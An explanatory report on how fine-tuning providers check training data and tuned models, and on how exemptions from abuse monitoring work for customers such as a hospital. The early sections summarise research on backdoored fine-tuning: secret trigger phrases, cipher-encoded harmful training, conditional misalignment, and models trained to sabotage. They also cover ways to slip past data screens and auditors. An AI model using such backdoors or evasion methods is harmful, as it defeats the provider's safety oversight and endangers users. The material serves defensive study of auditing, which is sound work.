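A provider can test the tuned model without access to the training file by sending it a standard list of harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils. Qi and colleagues used this method to measure how much fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset weakened models' safeguards. The test suits accidental weakening well, because an honest customer has no reason to hide anything.

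A dishonest customer can hide harmful behavior from tests of the tuned model. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, so that it would comply with harmful requests only when they included a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate on the standard list was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, but rose to 63.3% with the phrase added.

Models can also acquire something like a backdoor by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the models gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time respectively. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

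In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Even after further training on 10,000 helpful examples, models that had learned from insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

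So a tester needs to know roughly what the training data looked like, though for the fish recipes, "recipes, many with seafood" might have been enough. A hospital could tell its provider that the file contains patients' messages and nurses' replies, and the provider could write test questions in that form without seeing any real messages. A malicious customer would lie about the file's contents, and none of these experiments tested how much even an accurate description would help.

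#### Comparing the tuned model with the original

The provider also has the original model, and comparing its weights with the tuned model's can reveal what the training changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method, Watch the Weights, that subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones, layer by layer, and finds the directions in which they changed most. On models with known backdoors, a monitor built on those directions stopped up to 100% of the requests that used the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless requests. But the monitor runs on each request as it arrives, so the provider must still be able to check the customer's traffic in memory.

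Another method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the two models' internal activity while they process the same text. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the method works less well when the training file mixes in unrelated data, as real files often do. The paper's results are an AI grader's scores for descriptions of whole models, so they can't be compared with a detection rate for individual requests.

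*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes another approach, using a small add-on that gets a tuned model to describe what fine-tuning has taught it. The researchers tested it on nine models that answered harmful requests only in code. Their training data were either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading the file might have found nothing. Depending on the model, 7% to 28% of individual answers identified the hidden behaviour. A further step condensed many answers into five guesses for a reviewer to check.

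These methods don't require the customer to hand over a readable file, but they may still reveal its contents. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports a method that compares the probabilities the tuned and original models give to possible next words. The method recovered invented facts from the training documents word for word, including names and numbers, across nearly all the models and subjects tested. The training was meant to teach the models those facts, whereas a patient's phone number would appear once in a long file, so the hospital's risk is probably lower. Still, a provider that promises not to read the training file should also say which comparisons it runs and who sees the output.

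### An auditor with both the data and the models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured what each kind of access adds. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, working as an agent. It could have access to any of these tools:

- reading individual training examples
- requesting a summary of the whole file from another model
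- questioning the tuned and original models side by side
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- adapting that benchmark to a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger phrase
- writing and running Python code

The auditor then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers made 13 tuned models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service. They trained eight on attacks from earlier research, including the obedient persona, insecure code with and without a trigger, two secret ciphers, and a file in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial. They trained the other five on benign data, including Alpaca, a set of questions about proteins and disease, and text in Kashmiri. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files. In the file with 1% adversarial examples, it flagged only ordinary examples.

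Each model went through 20 audits with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that caught the attack when the researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of benign audits.

| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
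| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The main result is the 56.2% in the last row. Reading the data was the most useful single form of access, while freely questioning the models was nearly useless on its own. The auditor used the data to decide what to ask. In one audit, it read three training examples and worked out the cipher, which it would otherwise have had to guess. It then sent both models a coded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model gave a confused reply, while the tuned one answered in code.

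However, Egler and colleagues didn't run the auditor with every tool except the training data. At a 1% false alarm rate, the standard benchmark alone did almost as well as the training data alone. Nobody knows how much a more persistent auditor could have found without the training data.

The 56.2% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The five benign models were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. Without Python, the same tools caught only 4.2% of attacks at that threshold, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, results with and without Python differed by less than a percentage point. A few high scores for harmless models probably account for most of the gap at 1%, so the 5% column is a better guide to what the tools add.

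Some of the false alarms had some basis. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. The auditor also gave the protein model high risk scores because it flagged the data as containing false medical information. A hospital's training file could easily be flagged for the same reason.

False alarms matter because honest customers far outnumber attackers. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten are malicious. At the headline rates, the auditor would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 of the rest. If an employee had to read each flagged file to resolve the flag, about 94% of the customers whose data they read would have done nothing wrong.

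Running more audits catches more attacks. When a second-stage auditor reviewed ten earlier audits and investigated further, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the data and questions to the models. A single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%. A basic audit cost about $1 and the fine-tuning itself averaged $120, so even ten audits would be affordable. Egler and colleagues also found that their results depended on which model did the auditing. A current model would probably do better than Sonnet 4, but attackers would adapt too, for instance by writing training examples meant to mislead the auditor.

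Studies from 2026 report higher detection rates on narrower problems. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for poisoned models, whose training someone has corrupted for a particular task. In one experiment, researchers poisoned 72 models but counted only the 16 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. The audit named the corrupted task in 15 of those 16 and raised no alarm on six clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two benign ones. The three models weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), automated agents alone missed the subtler sabotage, so a person had to read the transcripts.

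### What each refusal costs

When a customer refuses data inspection, the provider probably loses less safety than it might suppose, at least if the inspection is a moderation filter. Such a filter catches careless attackers but misses files designed to get past it, and it gives almost no indication of whether an honest customer's data will weaken the model's refusals. The loss is larger if the provider would have used the data to design its tests, because covert attacks are very hard to find without the data. That kind of inspection can be fairly light, since the auditor that broke the cipher had looked at only three examples.

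Refusing to let the provider test the tuned model may do more harm than refusing to let it inspect the training data. Tests are the most direct way to find accidental weakening of the model's safeguards, which can affect any customer, and forecasts from the data aren't accurate enough to replace them. Tests also intrude less, because the provider writes the questions and the answers to a standard list of harmful requests are unlikely to contain a patient's phone number. A determined comparison with the original model might still extract one. A hospital that wants to keep its nurses' replies private has a reasonable case for keeping the provider's staff out of the training file, but a much weaker one for refusing to let the provider check whether the tuned model still declines harmful requests.

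## What do the main fine-tuning services inspect, and can a customer be exempted?

OpenAI and Microsoft both check a customer's training file before training and test the tuned model afterwards, and neither describes a way to opt out. Their exemptions affect what they log and whether employees read it, so a hospital that objected to the checks themselves would have to use another provider. Microsoft also tunes OpenAI's models, so a customer could train the same GPT-4.1 under either company's rules.

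Egler and colleagues list these two checks among the usual defences against harmful fine-tuning, along with moderation of the model's answers once people are using it.

### How OpenAI checks the training file

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains the test of the finished model but not the check on the file, so customers may first learn of that check when it stops a job. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the error message. According to the message, the job failed either because too many of the examples violate OpenAI's usage policies or because the file "attempts to create model outputs" that would violate them. The second reason seems to concern what the file as a whole would teach, which is harder to judge than the number of bad examples, and the message doesn't explain how OpenAI judges this.

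The customer had already run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict threshold of 0.001, and it had flagged nothing. The customer had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble, but OpenAI rejected the file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Another user in the thread complained that OpenAI could accept a dataset and then block it a month later.

A customer in a second thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, also reported that OpenAI called a file unsafe even though almost all its examples had passed the public moderation tool. The customer asked whether the fine-tuning check was stricter than the public tool or added up small risks across the whole file. Someone else reported the same problem and thought the check was too strict.

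Outsiders can't examine the files behind these complaints, and some may have deserved rejection. But the complaints suggest that OpenAI's check differs from its public tool. The check has probably become stricter since 2023, when Qi and colleagues got 100 openly harmful examples past it, though that doesn't necessarily stop careful attackers. In 2025, Egler and colleagues trained all eight of their attack models through OpenAI's ordinary service.

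The hospital's replies about overdoses and self-harm are probably the lines most likely to cause trouble. The hospital could screen them first with the public moderation tool, since OpenAI lists that tool as storing no abuse logs or other customer content. A clean result would be mildly encouraging, but the hospital couldn't rely on it.

### How OpenAI tests the finished model

The 13 categories in OpenAI's test of a tuned model mostly concern harmful content, such as hate, threats, sexual material, violence and self-harm. Some are clearly defined, such as "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts like shoplifting. Customers can learn very little from other definitions, since "advice" means advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" mean data that violate them.

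None of the categories covers deception or insecure code. A model misaligned like those Betley and colleagues produced might fail because some of its answers were violent or hateful, but nothing on the list suggests that OpenAI checks for misalignment itself.

Suppose the test examines n answers in a category and f of them fail. OpenAI blocks the model when

f ÷ n > t

for at least one category, where t is that category's threshold. The guide gives neither n nor t, so a customer can't use it to work out how narrowly a model passed or failed.

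With 13 chances to fail, bad luck can matter. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each category by accident, and the categories were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

The real rate of accidental failure could be far lower, but a provider that wants few false alarms has to account for the other twelve thresholds when it sets each one.

The test itself can also go wrong. The customer in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training GPT-4.1 mini for the apparently harmless task of turning questions about data into analysis plans, but the tuned model failed. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset, whose model had previously passed, and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying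 rejected jobs. A hospital that retrained its model every few months could therefore have a release blocked by a change at OpenAI, even if its own data were fine.

When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were responsible and suggests using that information to improve the training data. This helps honest customers, but dishonest ones can also use the information to adjust the file and try again.

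OpenAI tests "the resulting model" after a fine-tuning job finishes, but it also lets customers use checkpoints from the last three epochs. The guide doesn't say whether OpenAI tests each checkpoint separately. An earlier checkpoint has had less training on the customer's data, but it won't necessarily behave better in every category.

### What an OpenAI exemption changes for a fine-tuning job

OpenAI stores training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and by default it keeps abuse monitoring logs for both for up to 30 days. Under its November 2026 documentation, neither is eligible for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), Private Retention or Safety Retention. A newer version of ZDR, which adds automated safety monitoring and requires customer-controlled storage, has the same eligibility limits.

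OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring keeps customer content out of abuse logs "across all API endpoints", apart from rare cases involving images and files. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same. A hospital approved for either should therefore be able to keep its patients' messages out of the 30-day logs for its fine-tuning jobs, but it can't stop OpenAI from storing the training file itself.

This exemption is worth having, but it protects less than its name suggests. If a message kept out of the abuse log is also in a stored file, authorised staff may still read it during an abuse investigation, so the exemption does little for the patient. The hospital would protect the patient more by deleting the file promptly after training.

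It may need to delete other copies as well. OpenAI advises customers to prepare their own tests before tuning, using examples held back from the same dataset. If the hospital ran those tests on OpenAI's Evals platform, OpenAI stored them under the same rules as the training file. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the platform's closing date as 30 November 2026. The notice covers access to the tests but doesn't mention deleting the underlying data, so a hospital that used Evals should ask what happened to its examples.

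A customer may also create another copy when it uses a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. OpenAI notes that its Responses interface stores the large model's answers for 30 days by default, which makes them easy to collect. With zero data retention (ZDR) on, OpenAI doesn't store them for this purpose, so the customer has to save them itself.

OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune some models on images. Its description of its scan for child sexual abuse material doesn't list fine-tuning among the services covered, so a hospital training on clinical photographs would have to ask OpenAI whether the scan applied to them.

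A customer-managed key doesn't exempt the hospital from any of these checks, because OpenAI's software has standing permission to decrypt the file. The key lets the hospital end that permission, but doesn't let it control what OpenAI inspects in the meantime.

### How Microsoft checks the training file

Microsoft has been more open about its first check, which scans the data before training starts for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. The customer doesn't pay for the failed job.

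When Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it presented this scan and the later test of the model as extra precautions, partly against "bad actors" who might adapt a powerful model for malicious purposes. But the four categories (violence, hatred, sex and self-harm) are a poor match for that worry, because they include nothing equivalent to OpenAI's "illicit" category. A file of polite phishing emails would seem to fall outside all four, though Microsoft's monitoring of the model in use might still catch such emails later.

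The scan can also block legitimate customers. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes trying to tune GPT-4o on data that included film and television excerpts. ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI", Microsoft's name for these checks.) After Microsoft rejected the data for violence, Cohen wrote a script to run each message through OpenAI's moderation tool and remove any conversation it flagged. Microsoft rejected the cleaned file as well.

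Cohen attributed this to a difference between the two companies' standards. That is probably right, though the script filtered less strictly than it appears to. It sets a threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so it removed only messages that OpenAI's tool flagged under its default settings. Cohen also complained that Microsoft's interface didn't identify the offending rows, which left no obvious way to repair the file.

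### A customer with modified filters and a failed job

In February 2025 a Microsoft customer asked for an exemption from the data check. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, explains that Microsoft had approved Ayala's organisation to modify the content filters on the models it deployed. The organisation wanted to train a classifier, and some of its examples were violent. Microsoft's check failed the job, and the error message listed "violence (70)" for the validation file.

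Removing those examples would have defeated the purpose, because a classifier can't learn to recognise violent text without examples of it. Ayala asked whether the existing approval could extend to the training checks, but the post shows no reply.

This is one unanswered forum post, so it doesn't prove that Microsoft never makes exceptions, but it fits Microsoft's stated policy. Microsoft sets the thresholds for evaluating tuned models, doesn't let customers change them, and keeps them separate from any content filters a customer has configured. Ayala's case suggests that the data check is also separate from those filters.

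Customers can easily confuse three kinds of permission. Approval to modify content filters changes what Microsoft blocks when people use a deployed model. Modified abuse monitoring stops Microsoft from storing prompts and outputs for human review. A customer who wanted to train on violent examples would need a third permission, an exemption from the fine-tuning checks, and Microsoft doesn't describe one. The lack of an exemption is awkward for organisations doing safety work, such as content moderation companies or suicide prevention services, because the scan may reject their most useful training data.

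The error in Ayala's case also concerned the validation file, so Microsoft evidently checks that file even though the model isn't trained directly on its contents.

### Microsoft's simulated conversations

If the data pass, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates conversations with it to check for the same four categories of harm. The general approach is the same as for testing the original models. If the model produces harmful content at an unacceptable rate, the customer can't deploy it and, again, isn't charged for the training.

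Besides using a private workspace, Microsoft protects the customer's data by running the evaluation on systems in the same geography as the customer's account and by not storing training data as part of the evaluation. In its data terms, last revised in October 2025, Microsoft repeats its promise to keep only the verdict.

Testing the model without saving the transcripts is a sensible compromise for a hospital. Microsoft's tests might lead the model to repeat something from a patient's message, and a saved transcript would then be a new copy of confidential data. Microsoft still finds out whether the model is dangerous in the ways it tests for.

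Keeping only the verdict also discards evidence that might be needed later. If Microsoft rejects the hospital's model for self-harm content because it gave a good answer to a suicidal patient, no transcript remains to show that the evaluator made a mistake. An investigator also couldn't learn later whether an approved model had passed easily or barely. Microsoft could recover some of this information by repeating the test while the model still exists, but the new conversations might differ from the old ones.

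Microsoft's sample rejection message lists the failed categories and includes advice to review the training data and resubmit. Failed jobs are free, so someone with bad intentions could keep revising a file at little cost. In an experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, a model practised against a data screen until it succeeded, which shows why repeated attempts could be a problem. Microsoft's page mentions no limit on them.

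Microsoft wrote that page when GPT-4o was among its most advanced tunable models, and some details may have changed, but the tests continued. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, as it stood in May 2026, a customer who pauses a job gets a usable checkpoint only after safety evaluations finish. Customers can pause only jobs that tune OpenAI's models. By then Microsoft was also offering to tune several open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the weights), including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and it is less clear whether those get the same tests.

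### Where Microsoft keeps the data

Microsoft stores uploaded training files, encrypted, in the customer's own part of its cloud until the customer deletes them. For most functions, customers can choose to manage the encryption key themselves. Microsoft's data terms describe human review of flagged prompts and outputs, but not of training files. That is somewhat better for the hospital than OpenAI's broader permission for staff to open stored data during an abuse investigation.

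Where Microsoft trains a model depends on which training tier the customer buys. With "Standard" training, Microsoft keeps the job in the region of the customer's account. "Global" training costs less, but Microsoft copies the data and the weights to wherever it has capacity. "Developer" training is cheaper still and also has no location guarantee. In one set of instructions, Microsoft recommends Global for its price and shorter queues, but tells customers who need to keep data in one region to choose Standard.

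Even Standard training wouldn't keep the Toronto hospital's file in Canada. In May 2026 Microsoft offered Standard training for OpenAI's models only in two American regions and one in Sweden, and didn't offer it for the open-weight models at all. So a hospital that chose an open-weight model because it sounded more private could have less control over where Microsoft trained it.

Microsoft removes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, but the model remains and the customer can deploy it again. A hospital whose unused deployment disappeared might wrongly assume that the weights had been deleted too. Customers can also copy a tuned model to another region, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copy.

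The table compares the two companies' rules for fine-tuning.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Check before training | Looks for policy violations in the file; detailed criteria not given | Scans for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness |
| Test after training | 13 categories; thresholds not given | Simulated conversations covering the same four categories; customers can't change the thresholds |
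| Record of the model test | Results by category in the job's event log | Only "deployable" or "not deployable" |
| Training file | Stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set | Stays until the customer deletes it |
| Abuse logs for the job | Up to 30 days by default | Data terms describe abuse logs only for prompts and outputs |
| Who may read the file | Authorised employees and specialised contractors, for support, abuse investigations or legal reasons | Data terms describe human review only for flagged prompts and outputs |
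| Exemption from logging | Yes, with approval, but the file stays in storage | Yes, with approval, for prompts and outputs |
| Exemption from the checks | None described | None described; one customer with modified filters still failed the data check |

### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules will soon matter mainly to customers with old files and models. On 7 May 2026, the company barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. OpenAI says that on 2 July it extended the ban to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

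If the hospital waits until the last day, 6 January, to tune a model, it would get only eight days of use for its money. The base models shut down on 14 January, and so do their "mini" versions, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

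OpenAI had been recommending fine-tuning to companies only a year earlier. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, recalls a 2025 report in which OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. In its email announcing the closure, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that writing better prompts had become "cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

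Some customers suspected other motives. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power and might bring fine-tuning back once it had built more data centres. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, told his LinkedIn followers that fine-tuning was too expensive, "risky" and slow for both vendors and users. He didn't specify the risks in the passage Sawers quotes.

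None of these sources connects the closure to safety or customers' privacy. Harmful tuned models and disputes over confidential data could make a fine-tuning service more expensive to run, but that doesn't show that either influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's stated reason is also plausible on its own. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks most engineers now prefer to improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model, while a small group of specialised companies trains more than ever.

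The change could help the hospital keep its data private. Instead of uploading a training file, the hospital could put several example replies in each prompt. Ordinary requests are eligible for ZDR, so OpenAI wouldn't need to store a file of patients' messages between requests. The hospital would also be using a model whose safety training fine-tuning hadn't weakened. However, it would have to send the same examples with every request, and it should remove names and phone numbers from them first.

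The wind-down notice covers new jobs and the use of tuned models. It includes no commitment to delete old training files, so the hospital should delete its own while staff still remember the project.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft has its own timetable for the same models. In February 2026 it gave customers until 31 March to start fine-tuning them. It said existing customers could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September and use their tuned versions until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and tuned versions keep working for another year. An existing Microsoft customer may therefore be able to run a tuned GPT-4.1 long after OpenAI has switched off the tuned versions it hosts.

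According to its guide, Microsoft was also testing reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 with selected customers in May 2026. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer supplies both the prompts and the grader, so a scan of the prompts alone could miss a grader that rewards harmful answers.

In May 2026, Google still offered to tune its Gemini models for business customers, and Amazon offered the same for Anthropic's Claude, as Sawers notes. AWS does not keep the file after a job, which is a better default for the hospital than storing it until someone remembers to delete it.

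A hospital with enough technical staff could also tune an open-weight model on its own computers. No provider would then hold the training file or insist on testing the tuned model. The hospital would have to do that testing itself, and its patients would depend on it to do so properly.

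## How are exemptions from abuse monitoring structured?

Providers monitor the prompts and responses of a deployed fine-tuned model much as they do for an ordinary model, but they waive part of this monitoring for some customers. Most waivers have similar parts: a rule about who qualifies, a list of what the provider stops doing, automated checks that continue, duties for the customer, and a way for the provider to revoke the waiver. Microsoft's waiver, called modified abuse monitoring, has all of these.

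### Microsoft's monitoring without an exemption

Suppose the hospital runs its tuned model on Microsoft's cloud, and a nurse pastes in a message from a patient who has taken too many lithium tablets. Classifiers label the message and the model's reply by type of harm and severity. Microsoft then looks for patterns across the hospital's requests, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Repeated attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety training) and large volumes of content rated as severe are both likely to produce a high score. A hospital could generate that much severe content just by answering many questions about overdoses.

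Another AI model usually reviews a sample of the flagged requests, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text for that step. An employee may read the exchange if the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but may not if the abuse is severe or recurring.

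### What modified abuse monitoring changes

Microsoft offers the exemption to customers who handle highly sensitive data, or who have no right to let Microsoft store and read their prompts. That describes many hospitals and law firms, but Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. They must also meet further requirements, and Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models.

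If Microsoft approves the hospital for an exemption, storage and human review stop, and only the automated review as prompts are processed may continue. Microsoft describes prompt handling the same way for base and tuned models, so the exemption should cover the hospital's tuned model.

A hospital can check the ContentLogging setting by opening the overview page for its AI resource and switching to the JSON view, which shows the settings as structured text. The entry reads "false" when storage is off and is missing when storage is on. Microsoft grants the exemption per subscription, its unit for billing and administration, so a hospital with several subscriptions should check each one. The check confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, but an outsider still has to trust that the system follows the setting.

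Preview features may follow different rules. Unless the documentation explicitly says otherwise, Microsoft may store data sent to previews of generative AI features, and its employees may read content that its automated systems flag. A hospital that lets its nurses try a preview feature could therefore expose their messages to human review again, even if it changes nothing else.

Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, which could mean missed abuse or false accusations. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags the overdose conversation, no one at Microsoft can look at the text and see that a nurse was helping a patient. Microsoft tells exempt customers to be ready to answer its notifications to avoid an interruption, so the hospital will need its own record of what its nurses sent and someone who reads the email account that receives the warnings.

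A customer may also come under pressure to give up the exemption. If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits, such as slower service or suspension. The hospital can refuse, but it can't download its tuned model and take it to another provider, so leaving would be harder than for a customer using an ordinary model. Agreeing to human review may be the only practical way to keep its tool running.

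### Turning off the filters takes another approval

Modified abuse monitoring leaves Microsoft's content filters running, so they could still block the patient's overdose message. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it, but customers need a separate approval, called modified guardrails, to turn the filters partly or fully off.

Both exemptions are limited to the same groups of customers, but they meet different needs. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, describes a company building a transcription tool for psychologists and psychiatrists. The filters kept blocking phrases that clinicians have to record, such as "no self-injury intentions". The company had relaxed the filters as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exception. Preventing Microsoft's staff from reading the notes wouldn't have solved the problem, because the filters would still have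 blocked those phrases.

A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the system couldn't reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Microsoft does allow narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical settings, according to the moderator, and usually expects safeguards such as:

- a signed business associate agreement
- verified identities for the clinicians
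- full logs of who accessed the data
- documented patient consent
- secure storage and rules for how long to keep the notes

These criteria seem sensible because they concern how the customer will use the model and who could misuse it. But they come from a forum reply, which isn't a statement of policy and doesn't quite match Microsoft's documentation. The moderator wrote that Microsoft doesn't support fully removing self-harm protections on general-purpose models, whereas Microsoft's access page describes an approval for turning filters fully off.

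### OpenAI's exemptions and its right to withdraw them

OpenAI customers ask the sales team about modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR). They need OpenAI's approval and must accept additional requirements. Once approved, they can choose either option for their whole organisation or for individual projects.

Modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) both keep prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs, except for some images. Only ZDR also stops OpenAI from storing answers in its Responses interface, even if the customer's software requests storage. A hospital using modified abuse monitoring could therefore keep a patient's message out of the abuse logs while OpenAI stored the reply in the Responses interface.

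An administrator can also set a project to "None", which disables the exemption for that project. This might be useful for testing with invented patients, but later connecting the same project to real messages would be a serious mistake. The hospital should restrict who can change the setting.

Either exemption makes the customer responsible for policing its own users. OpenAI still runs its automated checks, and for some models it adds extra ones for ZDR customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the rules for models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for their hacking abilities. If a ZDR customer sends a suspicious request, OpenAI may block only that request, sometimes partway through the answer. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can restrict one user or the whole organisation, and a customer who wants access back within seven days has to contact support.

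Extra blocking is reasonable when OpenAI doesn't store the text, since it can't review it later. But the blocking may affect innocent customers, especially security firms whose legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI can approve such firms for riskier work through its Trusted Access programme, but this approval doesn't include zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft also separates permission for riskier work from permission to keep that work private.

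OpenAI's strongest power to withdraw an exemption is Safety Retention, which lets it keep and read flagged content when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. To use this power, OpenAI declares a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer. It must notify the customer in writing first. The change doesn't affect how OpenAI treats content that its classifiers don't flag.

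OpenAI needs a severe risk to impose Safety Retention, but it can then keep anything flagged as a potential violation of its usage policies or the customer's agreement. A nurse's conversation about an overdose could be flagged and kept, even if OpenAI was investigating someone else at the hospital. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much notice it will give, how long the arrangement lasts or how a customer can challenge it.

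OpenAI can also move an exempt customer to Private Retention, under which it keeps encrypted logs that its staff don't normally read. Its terms require written notice for this change but don't mention a severe risk. A customer that has promised its own clients that no provider will store their data therefore can't treat ZDR approval as permanent. It needs a plan in case it receives notice, and probably a contract that gives it enough time to move.

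### Storage outside the United States

OpenAI requires an exemption before it will store data in any region outside the United States. To have its data stored in Canada, the Toronto hospital would need approval for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, plus a contract amendment. For eligible models released since 5 March 2026, regional service also costs 10% more.

This rule could surprise a customer that doesn't mind abuse monitoring but has to keep its data in one country. To get Canadian storage, the hospital would have to take on an exemption's duties, including responsibility for its users' conduct. To send images, it would also need approval for an "enhanced" version of the exemption.

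In Europe, Safety Retention and Private Retention also satisfy OpenAI's requirement, but for Canada OpenAI lists only ZDR and modified abuse monitoring. If OpenAI withdrew ZDR from the hospital for one model, the hospital might therefore also lose Canadian storage for that model. OpenAI doesn't address this case, and the hospital should ask about it before signing.

### Google's exemption by contract

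Google Cloud exempts some customers from abuse monitoring without reviewing how they use its models. For most of Google's own models, a suspicious prompt may lead Google to log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and employees may read them. This applies only to customers under Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement, a different contract, are exempt by default, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers who aren't exempt can't protect these logs with a customer-managed key, because Google doesn't encrypt the logs with it.

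Smaller customers used to have more ways to get an exemption. In September 2025, Google Cloud also exempted customers who paid by invoice, and others could apply through a form. By August 2026, it had dropped the exemption for invoiced customers from its terms but still offered the form. For Google's own models, the form no longer appears in the November terms. Google may still grant exceptions for these models privately, but a small clinic can no longer find a published way to apply.

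Google also uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) more loosely than other providers. For a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It says the logs meet ZDR standards for customers with Master Agreements because it stores them in the customer's own environment and has no right to have people review them. That may be good protection, but it isn't zero retention in the ordinary sense. A hospital that had promised its patients that no copies would be stored would break that promise under this arrangement.

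### Amazon's exemption by model

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, starts with the model rather than the customer. Each model has a minimum retention mode. The main modes, from strictest to most permissive, are:

none < default < aws_review

"None" means that AWS writes nothing to lasting storage. "Default" follows the model's own policy, and "aws_review" permits both storage and human review by AWS. The customer can choose a mode for its account or for a project. AWS's *Data retention* gives the rule for working out which one applies to a request:

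effective mode = first value other than "inherit" in (project → account → model default)

Suppose the hospital sets its account to "none" and its project to "inherit". The project then follows the account, so the effective mode is "none". Claude Opus 4.8 permits this mode, so a request to it goes through and AWS stores nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 requires "aws_review", so AWS rejects a request to that model.

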